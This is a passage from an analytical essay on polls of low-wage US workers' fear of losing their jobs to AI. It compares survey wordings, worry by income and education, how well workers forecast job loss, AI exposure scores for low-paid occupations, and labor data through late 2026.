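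This is still a guess about how people would have answered a question they never saw. To settle it, a pollster would need to split one sample at random, give each half a different wording and compare the results. Both halves would then share the same sample, date and definition of income, so any difference beyond chance would come from the wording.

The 10% figure probably understates fear because it misses people who think they are more likely than not to lose their job but wouldn't state it as a fact. The 49% figure overstates it because it includes people with only a mild suspicion about some unspecified year. A range of 10% to 17% is a better estimate of how many low-wage workers are convinced that AI will take their job. The 49% figure better supports the looser claim that about half of them, when made to choose, lean toward thinking it will happen someday.

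### One's own job and everyone else's

Workers in the Boston Fed survey were six times as likely to expect AI to cause layoffs or shrink the workforce in their industry as to worry about their own job. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 65% expected disruption in their industry and 3% worried about their own job. In educational services, the figures were 30% and 2%.

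Polls about the whole country show a similar pattern. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. *‘I don’t need help’* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) described a Fox News poll in which about six in ten registered voters thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over five years. Yet about seven in ten employed voters in that poll were not very or not at all concerned that AI could eliminate their own jobs.

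These answers are compatible. If ten workers in an industry of 100 will lose their jobs to AI, all 100 would be right to expect layoffs in the industry, and 90 of them would also be right to think their own jobs are safe. Even someone who expects only a handful of layoffs in a large industry could truthfully answer yes to the Boston Fed's industry question.

Some of the gap may still be wishful thinking, but workers also know their own jobs well. A school cook can see how little of her day a chatbot could take over, while most of what she knows about accountants and programmers comes from the news. Bracha and colleagues concluded that workers expect AI to restructure many jobs more than they expect it to displace people on a large scale. In consumer services, leisure services and business services, the industries where the most people feared for their own job, between 37% and 55% also expected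 AI to create new positions.

HarrisX's 49% is unusual for a question about a person's own job and looks more like other polls' results for the economy at large. It is also close to the 53% of the same workers who thought AI would make it harder for low-income Americans to get ahead. Some respondents may have been thinking of the general situation when they answered the personal question, but the weak link between workers' opinion of AI and their career expectations is evidence against that.

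The main risk for readers is comparing one poll's figure about people's own jobs with another's figure about jobs in general. Someone who compared the Boston Fed's 10% from 2025, which was about workers' own jobs, with Pew's 71% from 2026, which was about all US jobs, could wrongly conclude that fear of AI had grown sevenfold in half a year.

### Are low-wage workers more fearful than better-paid ones?

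HarrisX surveyed only people earning under $50,000, so its 49% figure can't show whether they are more worried than people who earn more. If HarrisX had asked people earning $120,000 the same question on the same panel, it might have found 30%, or 49% again.

Other polls do show more fear among people with less money. In the Ipsos survey, 10% of workers earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace their job, compared with 5% of high-wage workers. Ipsos did not publish the size of either group. If they had about 300 and 400 people, the margin of error on the difference would be around 4 points, so the gap is probably real but could be quite small. The gap by race was larger, with 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expecting AI to replace them. Black workers earn less on average, so some of the difference by income may reflect race, or some of the difference by race may reflect income.

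Pew divided workers by family income and asked about a milder outcome, whether AI would lead to fewer job opportunities for them in the long run. In October 2024, 37% of lower-income workers expected fewer opportunities, compared with 33% of middle-income and 26% of upper-income workers. These figures understate the difference because the totals include workers who had not heard of AI at work, and Pew did not ask them the question. They were 26% of lower-income workers but only 8% of upper-income workers. Among the workers Pew asked, 50% of those with lower incomes (37 ÷ 74) and 28% of those with upper incomes (26 ÷ 92) expected fewer opportunities.

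Pew's 50% is almost the same as HarrisX's figure and comes from a randomly recruited panel, which makes it the best evidence that HarrisX was measuring something real. But fewer opportunities could just mean a harder job search or fewer promotions, so Pew's result doesn't confirm that half of low-wage workers expect to lose their jobs.

Gallup also found a gap by income in 2023. According to *Replaced by a Machine?*, America's New Majority Project's summary of that poll, 27% of workers with incomes under $100,000 worried about obsolescence, compared with 17% of those with higher incomes. The lower group is very broad and includes workers earning $90,000, who have little in common with HarrisX's low-wage respondents.

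The results by education are less consistent, as the table shows.

| Survey | Measure | By income | By education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, June 2026 | AI will replace their job | 10% under $50,000; 5% high-wage | Not reported |
| Pew (Lin and Parker), Oct. 2024 | Fewer opportunities for them | 37% lower; 33% middle; 26% upper | 33% without a bachelor's; 35% bachelor's; 24% postgraduate |
| Gallup, Aug. 2023 | Worried about obsolescence | 27% under $100,000; 17% above | 24% non-graduates; 20% graduates |
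| Boston Fed (Bracha and colleagues), Dec. 2025 | Worried about losing their job to AI | Not reported | 14% doctorate; over 11% professional degree; 10% of all workers |

College graduates used to worry much less about technology than other workers did. The share of graduates who worried rose from 8% in 2021 to about 20% in 2023, HR Dive reported, and Gallup found that the two groups had become similar. ChatGPT came out between those two polls, and it was better suited to office tasks such as drafting reports than to manual work such as cleaning.

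Gallup's August 2026 poll doesn't clearly show whether graduates or other workers worry more. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report on the poll, put worry at 29% among graduates and 25% among others. But its 2017 figures, 15% for graduates and 10% for others, conflict with Gallup's account of that period, so the two groups' labels may be swapped. The poll also included only 507 workers, so a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance, whichever group was higher. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, worry was fairly even across education levels.

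In the Boston Fed's 2024 survey, no one with a doctorate or a professional degree, such as a law or medical degree, was worried about losing their job to AI. A year later, 14% of those with doctorates and more than 11% of those with professional degrees were worried. Most people with these degrees are well paid. But there can't be many of them in a survey of 1,300 household heads. If 30 had doctorates, 14% would be about four people, and a few different participants could have produced much of the change. The rise alone doesn't establish that professionals are now more worried than low-wage workers such as cashiers.

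In Pew's survey, about 63% of workers who had heard of AI being used in the workplace were worried about it, whether or not they had at least a bachelor's degree. Among all workers, the shares were 57% for those with a degree and 48% for those without. These figures differ because Pew counted everyone who hadn't heard of AI's use at work as not worried, and 91% of workers with a degree had heard of it, compared with 76% of those without.

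Using AI appears to make people more afraid of it, which would tend to raise fear among better-paid workers, who use it more. Makridis found that frequent users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear losing their job within five years. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, people who used AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who did not. About 20% of workers with incomes under $50,000 used it, against nearly 50% of those with incomes over $200,000. Since lower-income workers are more fearful even though they use AI less, something else must outweigh this effect. They may think they are easier to replace or have more to lose, but none of these polls can separate the two explanations.

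A person's industry seems to matter at least as much as pay. In the Boston Fed survey, 23% of workers in consumer services and 21% in leisure services feared for their jobs, and both industries have many low-paid workers. Trade and transportation do too, but the share was 3% in the group that combined them with manufacturing. In Gallup's surveys, nearly a third of workers in finance and insurance, where pay is relatively high, thought their job would probably disappear within five years, according to the trade site People Managing People.

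Low-income workers are probably somewhat more fearful than high-income ones, but a lack of education predicts fear poorly. HarrisX mixed income with education by excluding anyone with more than a bachelor's degree. A low-paid adjunct lecturer with a doctorate, for example, would not have qualified for the survey, though she could be among the workers most worried about AI.

### The trend through 2026

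Worry about losing a job to technology has risen since the HarrisX survey. In Gallup's polling, the share of employees who thought they were likely to lose their job to technology within five years rose only slightly from 13% in 2019 to 14% in 2023 and 15% in 2025, then reached 18% in February 2026. Among employees whose organizations had adopted AI, it was 23%.

The share who worry about obsolescence has risen less steadily. It was 13% in 2017 and 22% in 2023, fell to 20% in 2025, and reached 27% in August 2026, the highest Gallup has recorded. Much of the recent increase came from younger workers. Among those aged 18 to 44, 34% were worried, eight points more than in 2025, compared with 19% of those 45 and over. HarrisX's respondents were fairly young, which may have raised its figure a little. Gallup's figures imply that increasing a group's share of under-45s by 15 percentage points would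 raise the share who worry by only about two points.

Adults have also become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs nationwide. The share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer US jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%.

None of these pollsters has published a trend for low-wage workers alone, so nobody knows whether those workers' fears have grown faster or slower than other people's. The size of the latest rise among all workers is also uncertain. Each of Gallup's August polls included about 500 workers, so the seven-point rise has a margin of error of at least five points.

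## How well workers foresee job loss, and what the fear changes

Nobody can check how accurately HarrisX's respondents predicted losing their jobs to AI, because the survey set no deadline and didn't ask for a numerical estimate. Economists who study how well workers foresee job loss ask a narrower question, then wait to see what happens.

### How economists check the forecasts

In its Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE), the New York Fed asks workers for the percent chance that they will lose their main job in the next 12 months. *Expectations Data, Labor Market and Job Search* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2022) lists similar questions in surveys from Britain, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. Most cover 12 months, but the German one covers two years.

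It's easier to judge a group's estimates of job loss than one worker's. If a worker puts her chance at 10%, neither losing her job nor keeping it proves her wrong. But if 100 workers all say 10% and about 10 lose their jobs, the group forecast well. If only 3 do, the group was too pessimistic.

One way to check workers' answers is to compare them with statistics for the whole workforce. *Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, New York Fed, November 2026) does this for workers' perceptions and expectations of losing and finding jobs.

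The result of such a comparison depends on whether it counts layoffs or the people laid off. Suppose employers lay off 1% of their workers every month. That is 12 layoffs a year for every 100 jobs. But some people lose two or three jobs in a year, so perhaps only 8 in 100 workers lose at least one. If workers had put their chance of losing a job at 14% on average, they would look slightly too pessimistic by the first measure and much too pessimistic by the second.

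A workforce total also can't show whether the people who worried were the ones who lost their jobs. To find out, economists have to go back to the same people a year later. Mueller and Spinnewijn argue that researchers can measure bias properly only if the forecast and the outcome concern the same risk, period and group of people.

### Too gloomy on average, but better than guessing

*Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a paper by economists at the Reserve Bank of Australia, uses HILDA, a survey that interviews the same Australian households every year. The paper compares each worker's stated chance of losing their job with whether they had lost it by the next interview.

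Workers lost their jobs less often than they expected, whether they thought the risk was small or large, and the gap was widest among the most worried. Some people resign when they see a layoff coming, which could make an accurate forecast look too high. But expected job loss was still higher on average than the share of workers who left for any reason, including voluntarily.

Workers' answers still helped to predict job loss. When a worker's stated chance of losing her job was one percentage point higher, her actual chance was 0.10 to 0.18 points higher. The answers helped even after the economists accounted for observable characteristics such as age, industry and time in the job, so workers evidently know things about their own jobs that don't appear in the data.

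Workers can be far off on average and still be useful forecasters, as this invented example shows. Of 100 workers, 80 put their chance of losing their job at 5% and 20 put it at 50%.

| | Said 5% | Said 50% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Job losses they expected | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Job losses that happened | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Share who lost their job | 2.5% | 10% | 4% |

Together, the workers expected 14 job losses and 4 occurred, so they overestimated the risk more than threefold. Yet workers who put their chance of losing their job at 50% were four times as likely to lose it as those who said 5%. Their expectations differed by 45 percentage points and their actual risks by 7.5, so each extra point of expected risk corresponded to about 0.17 points of actual risk. That ratio is near the top of the Australian range.

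American workers' answers also help predict job loss. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph, 2019), an article on the New York Fed's blog, followed people in the SCE for a year after they answered the job-loss question. Of those who lost their job, 10% had put the chance above 80%, compared with 2% of those who kept it. The difference remained after the economists controlled for gender, age, education, race and marital status.

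Low estimates were less useful than high ones. Workers who kept their job were only somewhat more likely to have put the chance of losing it below 10% than workers who lost theirs (nearly half, compared with 38%).

These percentages show what share of the workers who lost or kept their jobs had expected to lose them. A worried worker needs to know how often that expectation comes true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers lose their job in a year. Five of those 50 had put their chance of losing it above 80%, and so had 19 of the 950 who kept their job. Of these 24 workers, 5 lost their job, or about 21%. That is about four times the average worker's risk, but most of them kept their job.

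If the same holds for AI, the 17% of HarrisX's respondents who chose the strongest "likely" answer may well face more risk than the 21% who chose the strongest "unlikely" one, though most of the 17% could still be wrong.

### Why the forecasts miss

Workers have difficulty forecasting their own job loss because it takes several predictions, and each can be wrong. The Australian economists pointed out that a worker has to predict how the economy will do, how that will affect her employer, and whether the employer will then cut her job or someone else's.

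Workers also know less about employers than they might think. In *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk*, Lehner, Talesara and Wickard (2025) studied unemployed people in Austria, where some firms consistently have much higher layoff rates than others. The job seekers preferred firms with fewer past layoffs but were often mistaken about which firms those were.

Fear of losing a job can also lead workers to act in ways that prevent the loss. A warehouse worker who hears that her shift may close, and finds another job before it does, counts as someone who expected to lose her job and didn't, even though she read the signs correctly. The same is true of a clerk who works harder after a warning and persuades his manager to keep him.

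Some of the error may come from how people use percentages. Psychologists have found that people tend to overstate small chances and understate large ones, and most workers have a small chance of losing their job within a year. The Australian economists doubted that this fully explained the error, because the overestimates grew rather than shrank as the actual risk rose.

Pessimism may also contribute. In the Australian data, workers who overestimated their chance of losing a job were slightly more likely to underestimate their chance of finding one. But people aren't pessimistic about work in general. Unemployed Australians typically overestimated their chance of finding a job, and Mueller and Spinnewijn report that studies of job seekers consistently find the same.

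The size of the error also changes with the economy. Australian workers' expectations rose by more than the actual risk in the 2001 downturn and again in the global financial crisis. In the US, *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles* (Du, Monninger and colleagues, 2025) found that expectations are slow to reflect changes in the risk. Both findings can be true, since workers can react late and then overreact. Because the error varies, economists can't correct for it by subtracting the same number every year.

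### Income and education

In *Worker Perceptions of Job Insecurity in the Mid-1990s*, Manski and Straub found that American workers with more schooling tended to see less chance of losing their jobs, and that Black workers put their chance at nearly double what white workers did. The groups that expected more job loss may still have forecast accurately, if their members really were more likely to lose their jobs.

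More recently, the pattern by education has reversed. A Newsday commentary noted that college graduates had become the group most worried about losing their jobs in the University of Michigan's consumer surveys. That had happened for a sustained period only once before, after the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s. The SCE showed a similar split. This fits Gallup's finding that graduates worried more about technology after ChatGPT's release, although other things have also made it harder for graduates to find work.

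In October 2026, SCE respondents put the chance that US unemployment would be higher in a year at 45.3%, the highest since April 2020, according to *Low unemployment, but job worries persist* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). People without a college degree drove the increase. The question was about national unemployment, not the respondents' own jobs.

Education is a poor guide to any one worker's answer. Manski and Straub found that education, even combined with age, sex, race, type of employer and year, explained only a small part of the differences between workers' answers.

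### The latest figure, and why it doesn't combine with the 49%

SCE respondents gave an average 15.4% chance of losing their job within 12 months in November 2026, up from 13.9% in October (Revell, 2026, *Consumers expect inflation to ease, but another concern is growing*). The series had averaged 14.15% over its life as of April 2026 (YCharts, 2026, *US Job Separation Expectations*).

The latest one-month rise of 1.5 points is similar to one a year earlier, when the series went from 13.8% in November 2025 to 15.2% in December. That rise had reversed by February, when the figure was back at 13.8%. A few more months of data will show whether the latest one does too.

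HarrisX finished its survey in November 2025, when the SCE figure was the lowest since December 2024, according to the New York Fed. So at about the same time, Americans gave a fairly low average chance of losing their job within a year, and half of low-wage workers said they were likely to lose theirs to AI. An average chance and a share of workers are different measures, so subtracting 15 from 49 doesn't show how many workers have an unrealistic fear of AI, and dividing 15 by 49 doesn't show how many of the fears will come true.

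The 15.4% is an average of chances, while the 49% is a share of people. Two workplaces with 100 employees each could have the same average of 15% but different numbers of people who think job loss is likely. If everybody in the first puts the chance of losing their job at 15%, nobody there would say job loss was likely. If 15 people in the second are certain they will lose their job and the other 85 see no risk, 15 people would say it was likely.

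The two figures also cover different periods and different people, since the SCE includes workers at all pay levels. The New York Fed asks about job loss from any cause, including AI, so fear of AI can't be added to its figure as a separate risk.

If the average SCE respondent sees a 15.4% chance of losing their job in the coming year, at most 31% can have put their chance above 50%, because a larger share would by itself push the average higher (0.31 × 50 is already 15.5). The true share is probably far lower. Karahan and colleagues found that it was 10% in their data. So unless low-wage workers are much more worried than others, most of HarrisX's 49% were probably not thinking about the coming year.

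### What past forecasts can't show about AI

All the evidence on how accurately workers predict job loss comes from ordinary job loss over a year or so, which workers have some experience of. They may have seen a store lose customers, or noticed that the manager has stopped giving them shifts. Karahan and colleagues suggested that people judge their job's safety from such signs, including how their employer and industry are doing and how their bosses treat them.

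Such signs may be of little use in predicting job loss to AI. A company can decide to replace a whole call center team with software even when the center is busy and profitable and its agents have excellent reviews. To foresee this, an agent would have to forecast how good the software will get and when it will be cheap enough, which even AI companies have trouble doing.

Workers did not foresee the last great shock to employment, and few experts did either. ActionForex's *New York Fed: Consumers see chance of job loss jumped* reports that the average SCE answer rose by 4.7 points in March 2020 to 18.5%, then a record, which puts the February figure at 13.8%, the same as in November 2025. Within weeks, the pandemic had put millions of Americans out of work. This shows that workers can overestimate the risk in most years and still badly underestimate it in a year of mass job loss.

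Using the Australian results to lower the 49% would therefore be a mistake. Even if workers exaggerate the risk of ordinary layoffs, they may not exaggerate the risk from AI by the same amount, or at all.

Some evidence supports the reassuring view. The Minneapolis Fed's *To identify true sources of employment and income risk, ask workers* (2026) describes research, also based on survey data, in which productivity shocks such as changing technology mattered less for workers than economists had thought. Workers' skills and how well they fit their jobs mattered relatively more. But the data cover past technologies, and it is disputed whether AI will resemble them.

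### What the fear does without a layoff

Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, found that workers worried about AI saved less. Textbook economics suggests that people who fear losing their job will save more in case it happens, which economists call precautionary saving.

In the Boston Fed's AI questions in the Survey of Consumer Expectations, workers who worried about losing their jobs to AI were significantly more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next 12 months. This was true in both 2024 and 2025.

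Money trouble seems to be an important part of the explanation. In 2025, the survey asked whether people could still afford the goods and services they had bought the year before. The Boston Fed's *Worker survey* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that among those who could afford less, workers worried about AI were twice as likely as those who weren't to expect to save less.

The economists suggested that the worried workers may already have been in financial distress, or expecting it, which limited their ability or desire to save. They concluded that the two worries reinforced each other. This is especially plausible for low-wage workers. A home health aide who spends her whole paycheck on rent, food and gas can't put money aside, however seriously she takes the threat of losing her job.

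But the survey can't show that fear of AI caused anyone to save less. Someone who has just had a large medical bill may expect to save less and also feel more exposed to every threat, including AI. Respondents also reported how much they expected to save, not how much they actually saved. And the groups are small, since about 10% of workers were worried about AI, or at most about 130 of the 1,300 people surveyed, and fewer still also had trouble affording things.

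Fear of AI also can't explain most of the overall change in saving plans. The share of workers who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings rose by 10 points, from 11% to 21%, while the share worried about AI rose by only about 5 points. Even if every newly worried worker had begun expecting to save less because of AI, that would account for about half the rise, and the real contribution must be much smaller.

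Among the worried workers, men and people over 45 were more likely than women and younger people to expect to save less. Older workers who had used AI on the job reacted much less strongly to the worry. They may have learned what AI can't do, or had more secure jobs to begin with.

Workers who correctly fear losing their jobs may cut their spending less when it happens. Karahan and colleagues found that households cut their spending by 3.5% when the head of the household became unemployed. They then compared people who had put their chance of losing their job well above the actual rate for people like them with those who had thought the chance was low. Households taken by surprise cut their spending by about 5%. Those who had expected the loss seem to have cut theirs by less, although that estimate is imprecise. Newly unemployed people mostly gave up vacations and put off buying things like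 furniture and appliances.

Many workers worry about losing their job and then keep it, so any spending they cut was cut unnecessarily. If enough people cut back at once, businesses lose sales and may lay people off. Du and colleagues estimated that about a third of the drop in US consumer spending during the Great Recession came from workers' perceptions of their unemployment risk. That figure comes from a model of a severe recession, and nobody has shown that fear of AI has had a comparable effect.

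Fear may also keep people in jobs they would otherwise leave. In *Rising Labor Market Anxiety and Declining Quits*, written for the Atlanta Fed, Lee (2026) examined how workers' growing anxiety about the labor market affects quits and moves between employers. Staying can be sensible. In October 2026, SCE respondents gave themselves only a 46.5% chance of finding another job if they lost theirs, and Irwin and Brown reported that the average spell of unemployment had reached 27.1 weeks. But changing employers is often how low-paid workers get a raise. A cashier who turns down a better-paid job because she thinks the newest hires will be laid off first gives up that raise even if AI never replaces her.

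## Which low-paid jobs AI can do, and what has happened to them

Workers have little information to help them predict how AI will affect their jobs, so researchers have examined the tasks that make up each job. They measure a job's exposure as the share of its tasks that they judge AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed job may disappear or just change, and the exposure score doesn't distinguish between the two.

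### How researchers score a job

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023), a paper by a team led from OpenAI. The team used O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks people do in each occupation. Human raters and an AI model judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality, as Lund, Euyang and colleagues explain in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026).

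Some tasks need only a chatbot, while others need extra software built around the model, such as a link to the company's calendar. The version of the scores that Manning and Aguirre (2026) use in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts the second kind as half:

exposure = (tasks a chatbot could speed up + 0.5 × tasks that need extra software) ÷ all tasks

Suppose a receptionist has eight tasks. The ratings and hours in this example are invented.

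| Task | What could halve the time | Counts as | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written inquiries | Chatbot | 1 | 2 |
| Draft letters | Chatbot | 1 | 3 |
| Type up notes | Chatbot | 1 | 1 |
| Answer routine calls | Chatbot with extra software | 0.5 | 8 |
| Schedule appointments | Chatbot with extra software | 0.5 | 6 |
| Update records | Chatbot with extra software | 0.5 | 4 |
| Greet visitors | Neither | 0 | 12 |
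| Sort mail | Neither | 0 | 4 |

The tasks add up to 4.5 out of 8, an exposure of 56%. The actual score for receptionists and information clerks is 58%.

The time saved is much smaller. The receptionist spends 24 hours a week on tasks that AI could speed up. Halving that time would save her 12 hours, or 30% of her week, but only if the office buys the extra software. A chatbot alone would save her three hours.

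In an office with one receptionist, those 12 hours probably won't cost anyone a job, because someone still has to be at the desk when visitors arrive. A hospital with 20 receptionists would save 240 hours a week, the equivalent of six full-time jobs. It could cut those jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

A list of tasks also leaves out part of the job. A good receptionist notices when a patient in the waiting room looks faint, for example, but the list may not include that. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would largely fail if tasks describe people's work poorly.

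### Are better-paid jobs more exposed?

In the 2023 scores, about 80% of US workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed, and 19% had jobs in which at least half were. Better-paid jobs that require a college education tended to have the highest scores, and Manning and Aguirre note that other exposure studies found the same. This makes sense for a technology that works with text, since lawyers spend much of the day reading and writing and dishwashers do very little of either.

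Office support is the major occupation group most exposed to AI, at 53%, compared with 40% for professionals and managers. It includes 17.8 million workers, many of whom earn less than HarrisX's limit of $50,000. So low-wage workers include some of the country's most exposed workers and many of its least exposed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a European study that used an index based on the same method, found the lowest exposure among workers such as garbage collectors and food preparation assistants.

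The 2023 scores are out of date because they describe what GPT-4 could do. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and others tried to redo them with three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on which model did the rating. That could turn an average of 20% into 72%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The ratings were more stable for purely physical and purely language-based work. They varied most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. So we can be fairly confident that a cleaner is less exposed to language software than a call center agent. It's much harder to rank a fast-food shift manager, who writes schedules and orders supplies but also fills in at the grill.

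To measure how exposed jobs are to AI, Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) combined estimates of what language models can do with records of how people used Claude, which is made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Uses that automate a task counted for more than uses that help a person do it. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) reports that 62% of sales work was exposed in theory, but only 27% by this measure.

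By this measure, customer service representatives (70%) and data entry keyers (67%) were the most exposed occupations after computer programmers. Thirty percent of workers had no measured exposure. The Decoder lists cooks, bartenders and lifeguards among them.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) reports results from the Real-Time Population Survey, which showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones they used AI for. Only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used AI at work. Among medical secretaries, 16.8% did, compared with a predicted 61%. The paper points to privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes as reasons for low use in jobs that handle sensitive records.

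Some low-paid workers used AI more than predicted. In laundries and dry cleaners, 49% of workers used it, about twice the predicted rate. Some of the smaller occupations probably had only a few respondents, so their rates may be unreliable, but even manual jobs involve some planning and writing that AI could help with.

A survey of workers can miss the kind of AI that threatens them most. If a clinic buys a system that books appointments over the phone, its receptionists may truthfully say they don't use AI while the system takes over their calls. Anthropic's records can capture this use, but only if the system runs on Claude. Low use by workers is therefore weak evidence that their jobs are safe.

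### Language software in call centers, offices and shops

The table shows how many people work in several large occupations, most of them low-paid, and what they earn. The numbers are rounded from 2024 Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data.

| Occupation | US jobs | Median hourly pay | Main technology to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2.8 million | $21 | Language software |
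| General office clerks | 2.5 million | $21 | Language software |
| Cashiers | 3.1 million | $15 | Self-checkout |
| Fast-food and counter workers | 3.8 million | $15 | Ordering screens and voice software |
| Hand laborers and material movers | 3.0 million | $18 | Robots |
| Heavy truck drivers | 2.2 million | $28 | Self-driving trucks |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 million | $17 | None yet on a large scale |

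Customer service representatives have the most reason for concern. Most of their job is talking to customers to give information, take orders and handle complaints, and this is their leading automated task in the list that CMSWire reprints in *Anthropic finds customer service reps among jobs most vulnerable to AI*.

Yet the BLS expects the number of these jobs to fall by only 5% between 2024 and 2034, as TechInformed reports, a loss of about 140,000 jobs. Across all occupations, projected growth was 0.6 points lower for each extra 10 points of exposure on Anthropic's measure, so a job with 70% exposure would on average grow about 4 points less over the decade than one with none. These projections could easily prove too optimistic, because the BLS bases them largely on past trends and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

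One reason for a slower decline is that software handles the easy calls first. Suppose a call center gets 400 simple calls a day that take 3 minutes each and 600 difficult ones that take 9. A bot that handles all the simple calls takes over 40% of the calls but only 18% of the work (1,200 of 6,600 minutes). The remaining agents spend all day on difficult calls, which may make their jobs worse.

General office clerks do a wider mix of work, and the 2023 scores put half of their tasks in the exposed group. Because each score covers a whole occupation, it doesn't show how exposure differs between a clerk who mostly enters invoices and one who also orders supplies, looks after the copier and knows which supplier to call when a delivery is late.

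The main threat to cashiers is self-checkout, which predates chatbots and doesn't need AI because customers do the scanning. The BLS expects cashier jobs to fall by about 10% over the decade, twice the rate for customer service representatives, even though the representatives' jobs are far more exposed to language models.

Fast-food order takers are more like call center agents, because software can listen to an order and read it back. McDonald's ended a trial of automated drive-through ordering at more than 100 restaurants in 2024, while Wendy's kept adding it to more of its restaurants. Order takers usually also handle payments, pour drinks and pack bags, so even when the software works, it may save the restaurant only part of a shift.

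### Robots, vehicles and care work

Language software can't do the physical work of a warehouse. To replace workers there, a company has to buy robots, rearrange the building around them and keep them running, so the change comes one warehouse at a time. Even so, Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, when it employed about 1.5 million people. Many of those robots carry shelves to workers who pick out the items by hand, which is still hard for machines when the items vary in shape and softness.

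Software companies can improve a chatbot for every customer overnight, and a call center can switch to it within weeks. A warehouse operator with a ten-year lease and working conveyor belts may wait years to replace its equipment, which gives warehouse workers more time than call center workers. But an automated warehouse needs fewer people from its first day, and the lost jobs are unlikely to come back.

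In the Real-Time Population Survey, no one reported using AI to drive a truck. But the survey relies on workers reporting their own use of AI, so it doesn't measure the use of self-driving trucks, which run on a different kind of AI. In 2025, Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks, and Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in several cities. Long highway routes are easier to automate than city deliveries, where someone has to find the door and carry the package.

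The truck drivers who face the earliest risk often earn too much to count as low-wage under HarrisX's $50,000 limit. A heavy truck driver working full time at $28 an hour makes about $58,000 a year. Delivery and taxi drivers are more likely to be under the limit. Of these two groups, only taxi drivers already compete with driverless cars, and only in some cities.

Home health aides, by contrast, help people bathe, dress, eat and move around at home. Software can write up the visit notes, but a person still has to get the client out of bed. The BLS expects employment of home health and personal care aides to grow by 17% over the decade, or more than 700,000 jobs, as the population ages. That is about five times the number of customer service jobs the BLS expects to disappear.

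An aide can still lose her job for reasons unrelated to AI. Health care companies announced 7,345 job cuts in November 2026, the most since January, and the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas linked planned cuts in the sector to changes in Medicare (Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026)).

### Jobs and hiring up to late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and had stayed between 4% and 4.2% for the previous five months. If AI had already put large numbers of people out of work, the rate should be rising.

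The rest of the November report was weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the Labor Department took 78,000 jobs off its earlier counts for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell partly because people stopped working or looking for work. The labor force shrank by 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Economists disagreed about whether this was bad news. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought employers couldn't find more people to hire.

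Several industries with many low-paid workers lost jobs that month:

| Industry | Change in jobs, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leisure and hospitality | −31,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −13,000 |
| Retail | −6,000 |
| Health care | +17,000 |

These figures don't show that AI caused the losses. Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, and its cooks and bartenders are among the workers with no measured exposure to AI. The numbers are also small. The margin of error for the monthly change in total jobs is over 100,000, so the overall loss of 6,000 could have been a gain. The figures are also for industries, not occupations, so a supermarket's cashiers and accountants both count as retail.

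Economists look for an effect of AI on jobs by comparing occupations with high and low exposure to it. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022, though they saw signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, summarized in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, found something similar in records from the payroll company ADP. Employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations but not in less exposed ones. Customer service was one of the affected occupations, which could matter a lot to low-wage workers because people without a degree often get their first office job in a call center. If call centers hire fewer of them, layoff counts won't include the people who were never hired.

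Dominski and Lee found a much larger effect. They compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later, using exposure scores that they updated as AI improved. Lund and colleagues report that an extra 10 points of exposure was associated with a drop in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. I find it hard to believe that AI alone caused this. Interest rates rose sharply in that period, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The losses were also concentrated in jobs that involve complex reasoning and problem-solving, so the study is less relevant to cashiers.

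Part of the disagreement may come from the exposure scores. Frank and others compared a decade of these measures and found that they were often only weakly related, and that some contradicted each other. None predicted unemployment well on its own. With so many measures available, someone might be able to pick one that supports the claim that AI has hurt exposed workers, or one that supports the claim that it hasn't.

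### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

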